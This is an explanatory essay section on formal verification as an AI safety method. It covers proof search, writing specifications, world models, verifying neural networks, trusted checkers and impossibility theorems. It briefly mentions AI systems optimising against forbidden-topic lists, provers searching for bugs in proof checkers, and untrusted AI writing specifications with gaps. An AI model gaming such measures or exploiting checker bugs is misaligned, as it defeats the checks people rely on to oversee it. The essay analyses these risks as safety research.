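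Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, made the case to ARIA, a British research agency, for combining world models with proofs. In August 2026 ARIA moved this work into a broader area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. Some people who like formal verification are wary of such plans. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, favours a portfolio of safety methods, as Dalrymple and colleagues do, but complains that many papers "substantially over-claim".

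### Finding the proof

Stronger reasoning helps most with the search for proofs. Dickson (2024) is sceptical about almost everything else in these proposals, but accepted in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that better AI would probably help find proofs. Since then, AI systems have written proofs of many millions of lines.

Tegmark and Omohundro explain why splitting a proof makes it easier to find. If a proof is a string of 40 binary symbols, there are about a trillion candidates, while two separate proofs of 20 symbols have about two million between them. But someone first has to find the statement at which to split, such as a loop invariant, and for program proofs this was usually the hard part. AI systems can now find some of these statements, which weakens one of the main reasons that proofs like seL4's take so much work.

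Proving the memory property for a large program means finding many invariants, for example that a certain variable always holds an address inside the permitted range. Better machine reasoning could automate most of this tedious work. But a prover can't start on the pathogen property until somebody has written down what to prove.

### Stating the property

If a process is allowed to use addresses 1,000 to 1,999, the memory property requires every write in every run to go to one of those addresses. A write to address 2,000 violates it. People may disagree about whether the property is enough, since it doesn't forbid reading other addresses, but they will rarely disagree about whether a given run satisfies it.

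The terms in the pathogen property are hard to define precisely. The weakened virus in a vaccine may or may not count as a pathogen. An explanation of how viruses spread helps medical students and might also help an attacker a little. It is also unclear whether an answer counts as help if the user could have found the same facts in a textbook.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They write that a robust definition of harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on all sorts of facts. One could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from the network, which is difficult while the network is a black box. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

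A simpler measure, such as a list of forbidden topics, can stand in for harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that this may work well until a system starts to optimise against the measure. A system trained to be as useful as possible while avoiding the forbidden topics will tend to find harmful answers that the list doesn't cover.

The problem is much easier for narrower properties. A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that he had attacked the most ambitious version of the proposal, while Dalrymple and colleagues had also suggested DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the list of forbidden sequences is fixed, this property is almost as easy to state as the memory property. But it doesn't cover pathogens missing from the list, or a chatbot that advises someone using a different machine.

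### Who checks a specification that an AI system wrote?

Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to make specifications easier to write. The systems could suggest specifications, criticise them, and produce cases where two candidate specifications differ.

Suppose one rule for a DNA synthesizer blocks every sequence that contains any part of a listed virus, and another makes an exception for parts that are harmless on their own. An AI system could point out that a vaccine laboratory's order for a harmless part would be allowed under the second rule but blocked under the first. This is useful because nobody may have thought of the case. But better logical reasoning won't settle whether the convenience for laboratories is worth the risk, so somebody still has to decide that.

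Provers can do some of the checking by showing that a specification isn't contradictory, or that it excludes a collection of programs known to be bad. The audits of IronFleet and Vero found real faults in roughly this way. Such a check compares one formal text with another, so someone also has to judge whether the bad programs in the collection are the ones that matter.

The case for using an untrusted AI system to write proofs does not extend to specifications, because no kernel rejects a specification with a gap. Even a system that is not hostile can write such a specification, as the high rejection rates in SWE-Proof show. A second AI system may detect the gap, but it may also share the misunderstanding that caused it.

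People therefore have to read the specification, which gets harder as it gets longer. For Fermat's Last Theorem, they had to read one short statement and could ignore the millions of lines of proof. The specification of seL4 has 4,900 lines. Dalrymple and colleagues see an advantage in explicit specifications because regulators and the public can dispute them, unlike a secret training procedure. This is a good argument for specifications that outsiders can understand. With stronger machine reasoning, people's work shifts from writing specifications to reading them and choosing between them.

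### Modelling the surroundings

For the memory property, the world model is a description of the processor. That description can be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. But engineers designed the processor to follow simple rules and can correct errors in the description.

Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating it together with a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, made of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data about its initial state. Google's scientists spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes.

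His other example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to check its software, but the guarantee did not cover the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

Dalrymple and colleagues have answered the objection that the world is too complex to model. Their simplest answer is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 1/10,000, this lower bound is about 99% after 100 steps, but only 37% after 10,000. The calculation is sound, but ε has to be estimated from observation, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate.

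They also suggest that a model need not predict what people do. It can allow a range of behaviour, as long as the proof covers all of it. This works very well for the memory property, where the model can let the process attempt any instruction and the proof can show that the hardware blocks every write outside the range. It fails for the pathogen property. If the model allows users to do anything with an answer, almost any informative answer about biology could contribute to a pathogen, so only a silent system passes. Permitting useful answers means restricting the model to realistic uses, which again requires predicting what people do.

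They also reply that an AI system can only be very dangerous if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan, so a model accurate enough for an attack may not be accurate enough for a guarantee.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that any safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Dickson could accept this and still object to the word "guarantee", though he does not oppose rough estimates of failure rates.

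Dickson doubts that stronger AI would produce the missing models, because human experts have already spent millions of hours on them and AGI would only add more experts of the same quality. This argument looks weaker now that AI agents have formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. But the agents did not have to measure anything for that, whereas whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not supply these facts, so someone has to infer them from data. Stronger reasoning can suggest experiments and make better use of the results, but the experiments still have to be done, and for human behaviour it is unclear which ones would be enough. In the plan written for ARIA, Dalrymple expresses the belief that suitable models will "eventually" be possible.

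### Something regular enough to reason about

Even with a perfect specification and world model, a prover can verify only a system whose workings it can reason about. Proofs about trained networks have covered only small networks or narrow properties. Tegmark and Omohundro call the inner workings of language models too messy for easy verification and expect that powerful verified systems will generally not be neural networks.

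Tegmark and Omohundro would instead use networks for learning and then replace them with ordinary code. A network is easy to train because small changes to its parameters have small, measurable effects. Once it has learned an algorithm, ordinary code could carry it out, and they see no reason to expect the code to perform worse. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described how an automatic method had extracted Python code from a network that had learned to add. The researchers then used Dafny to prove that the code adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers the network never saw in training.

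He called this a toy example. Addition has a short algorithm and a well-known specification, but nobody knows whether a reasonably compact program could do what a chatbot does. Tegmark and Omohundro also worry that only an AGI-level system might be able to turn all its own knowledge into code. In that case, the method would not be available before the danger it is meant to prevent. They suggest that a second AI system could instead study the first one's network from outside.

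Engineers may also be able to leave the network unverified and prove something about the rest of the system. Sanjit Seshia and colleagues (2022), whose work Dalrymple and colleagues summarise, recommend this for self-driving cars. There is no full specification for the network that recognises pedestrians, but engineers can specify that the car doesn't hit anything.

Suppose a car never drives faster than 20 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. It then needs at most 20²/(2·5) = 40 metres to stop. A sensor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second, so the car moves up to 2 metres between measurements. If a controller brakes fully whenever the distance is 42 metres or less, the car will not hit a stationary obstacle that the sensor detects from further away. This proof does not depend on how the car's neural network classifies the obstacle.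 It does not hold on ice, where the car slows down by less than 5 metres per second every second. If safety does depend on a learned component, Seshia and colleagues propose methods for automatically deriving the requirements that component must meet for the rest of the system.

Similarly, a verified operating system can confine a program to its own memory without any proof about the program. The scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues also permits an AI system whose network nobody understands, provided that a verifier approves each output, as a theorem prover's kernel does for proofs produced by an AI.

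This approach needs a test for outputs that is more reliable than the system itself. An address is easy to test. To test whether an answer helps make a pathogen, developers would probably use another trained network, which they would then have to verify too. Stronger reasoning might remove the obstacle where the network has learned a compact algorithm, and good design avoids it where a simple barrier is enough, but neither helps much with verifying that a system's answers don't help make a pathogen.

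### Trusting the checker

Bugs in the proof checker were a small problem long before AI provers existed, because the designers of systems like HOL kept the kernel small. More intelligent provers make the remaining bugs more dangerous because they could search for those bugs, so independent and verified checkers matter more. AI systems can help write such checkers, as they did for Philipp, as long as a checker that people already trust approves the result.

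A proof checker can't establish that a proof describes the machine actually in use. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that a DNA synthesizer matches the design in its proof, without hidden changes or manufacturing defects. The user of an online chatbot cannot inspect the machine at all. The same problem affects the memory property when the process runs on somebody else's server. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require continuous inspection of hardware and source code, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

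Tegmark and Omohundro would rely on secure hardware that checks the proofs and erases its secret keys when someone tampers with it. They list several challenges for future research, including proving that such hardware detects every physically possible attack. Better reasoning could improve the design, but someone still has to build the device correctly and make sure nobody swaps it for another.

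### Proofs that verified AI is impossible

Some recent papers argue that the whole project conflicts with theorems of logic. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at the same time. They define the three terms as follows:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
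- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

Let A be a system that classifies programs by whether they always stop, and assume that A itself always returns a result. Let G be a program that runs A on G's own code. If A classifies G as always stopping, G runs forever. Otherwise, G stops immediately.

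If A answered that G stops, the answer would be false. If A is safe, it never gives this answer, and so G does stop. Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and prove that G stops, but A can never give that answer. People can therefore solve a problem that A cannot, so A is not an AGI. A longer version of the proof also covers systems that don't always answer.

The proof is correct, but a system that fails only on programs like G would still be extremely useful. G is designed only to defeat A, and a different system could judge it correctly, as a person can. The definition of safety covers only false claims, so a chatbot that gives accurate instructions for making a pathogen counts as safe. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that looser definitions may allow a system to have all three qualities, although they prove a similar limit for systems that only have to give accurate probabilities.

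Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues more broadly that the alignment of an AGI, which he defines as a system that can carry out any computation and modify itself without limit, cannot be verified. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given safety property. Melo and colleagues (2025) had suggested avoiding this limit by restricting AI systems to finite machines that always stop. Gumbau Mezquita replies with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the first-order statements that are true in every finite structure.

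He concedes that one can decide whether a single finite system is safe by searching all its states, but adds that the search may be hopelessly long, as in chess, which has about 10^44 positions. However, a proof can avoid this search. For example, dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, because each domino covers one black and one white square and the missing corners have the same colour. Similarly, Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that works for every statement about all finite structures, but people can still prove particular ones, such as that every non-empty finite list of numbers has a smallest element.

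Gumbau Mezquita's main new result concerns systems that change themselves. If a rule for updating programs turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, then under some technical conditions no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update preserves its safety status. He concludes that one can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

A program that keeps changing can be proved safe even if the update that changes it would make some other safe programs unsafe. Suppose a program is safe if it always answers with an even number, and each update raises every answer by 2, except that 2 becomes 3. The update makes a program that always answers 2 unsafe. But a program that starts by always answering 4 will answer 6 after one update, then 8, then 10. Its behaviour never stops changing, and a one-line induction proves that it stays safe forever.

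A developer can build a system that installs an update only if a fixed checker has accepted a proof that the new version has the safety property and keeps the same checker. If the first version is safe, so is every later one. This avoids Rice's theorem, but the system will reject some harmless updates because nobody has found a proof for them. Gumbau Mezquita counts proof-carrying code among the measures that give up some generality, speed or exactness, and would presumably say that such a system is no longer an AGI.

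When a check for the memory property rejects harmless code, the harm is small because the programmer can usually rewrite the code to pass. These theorems don't yet matter for the pathogen property, because they all assume a definition of what counts as safe, and nobody has one yet.
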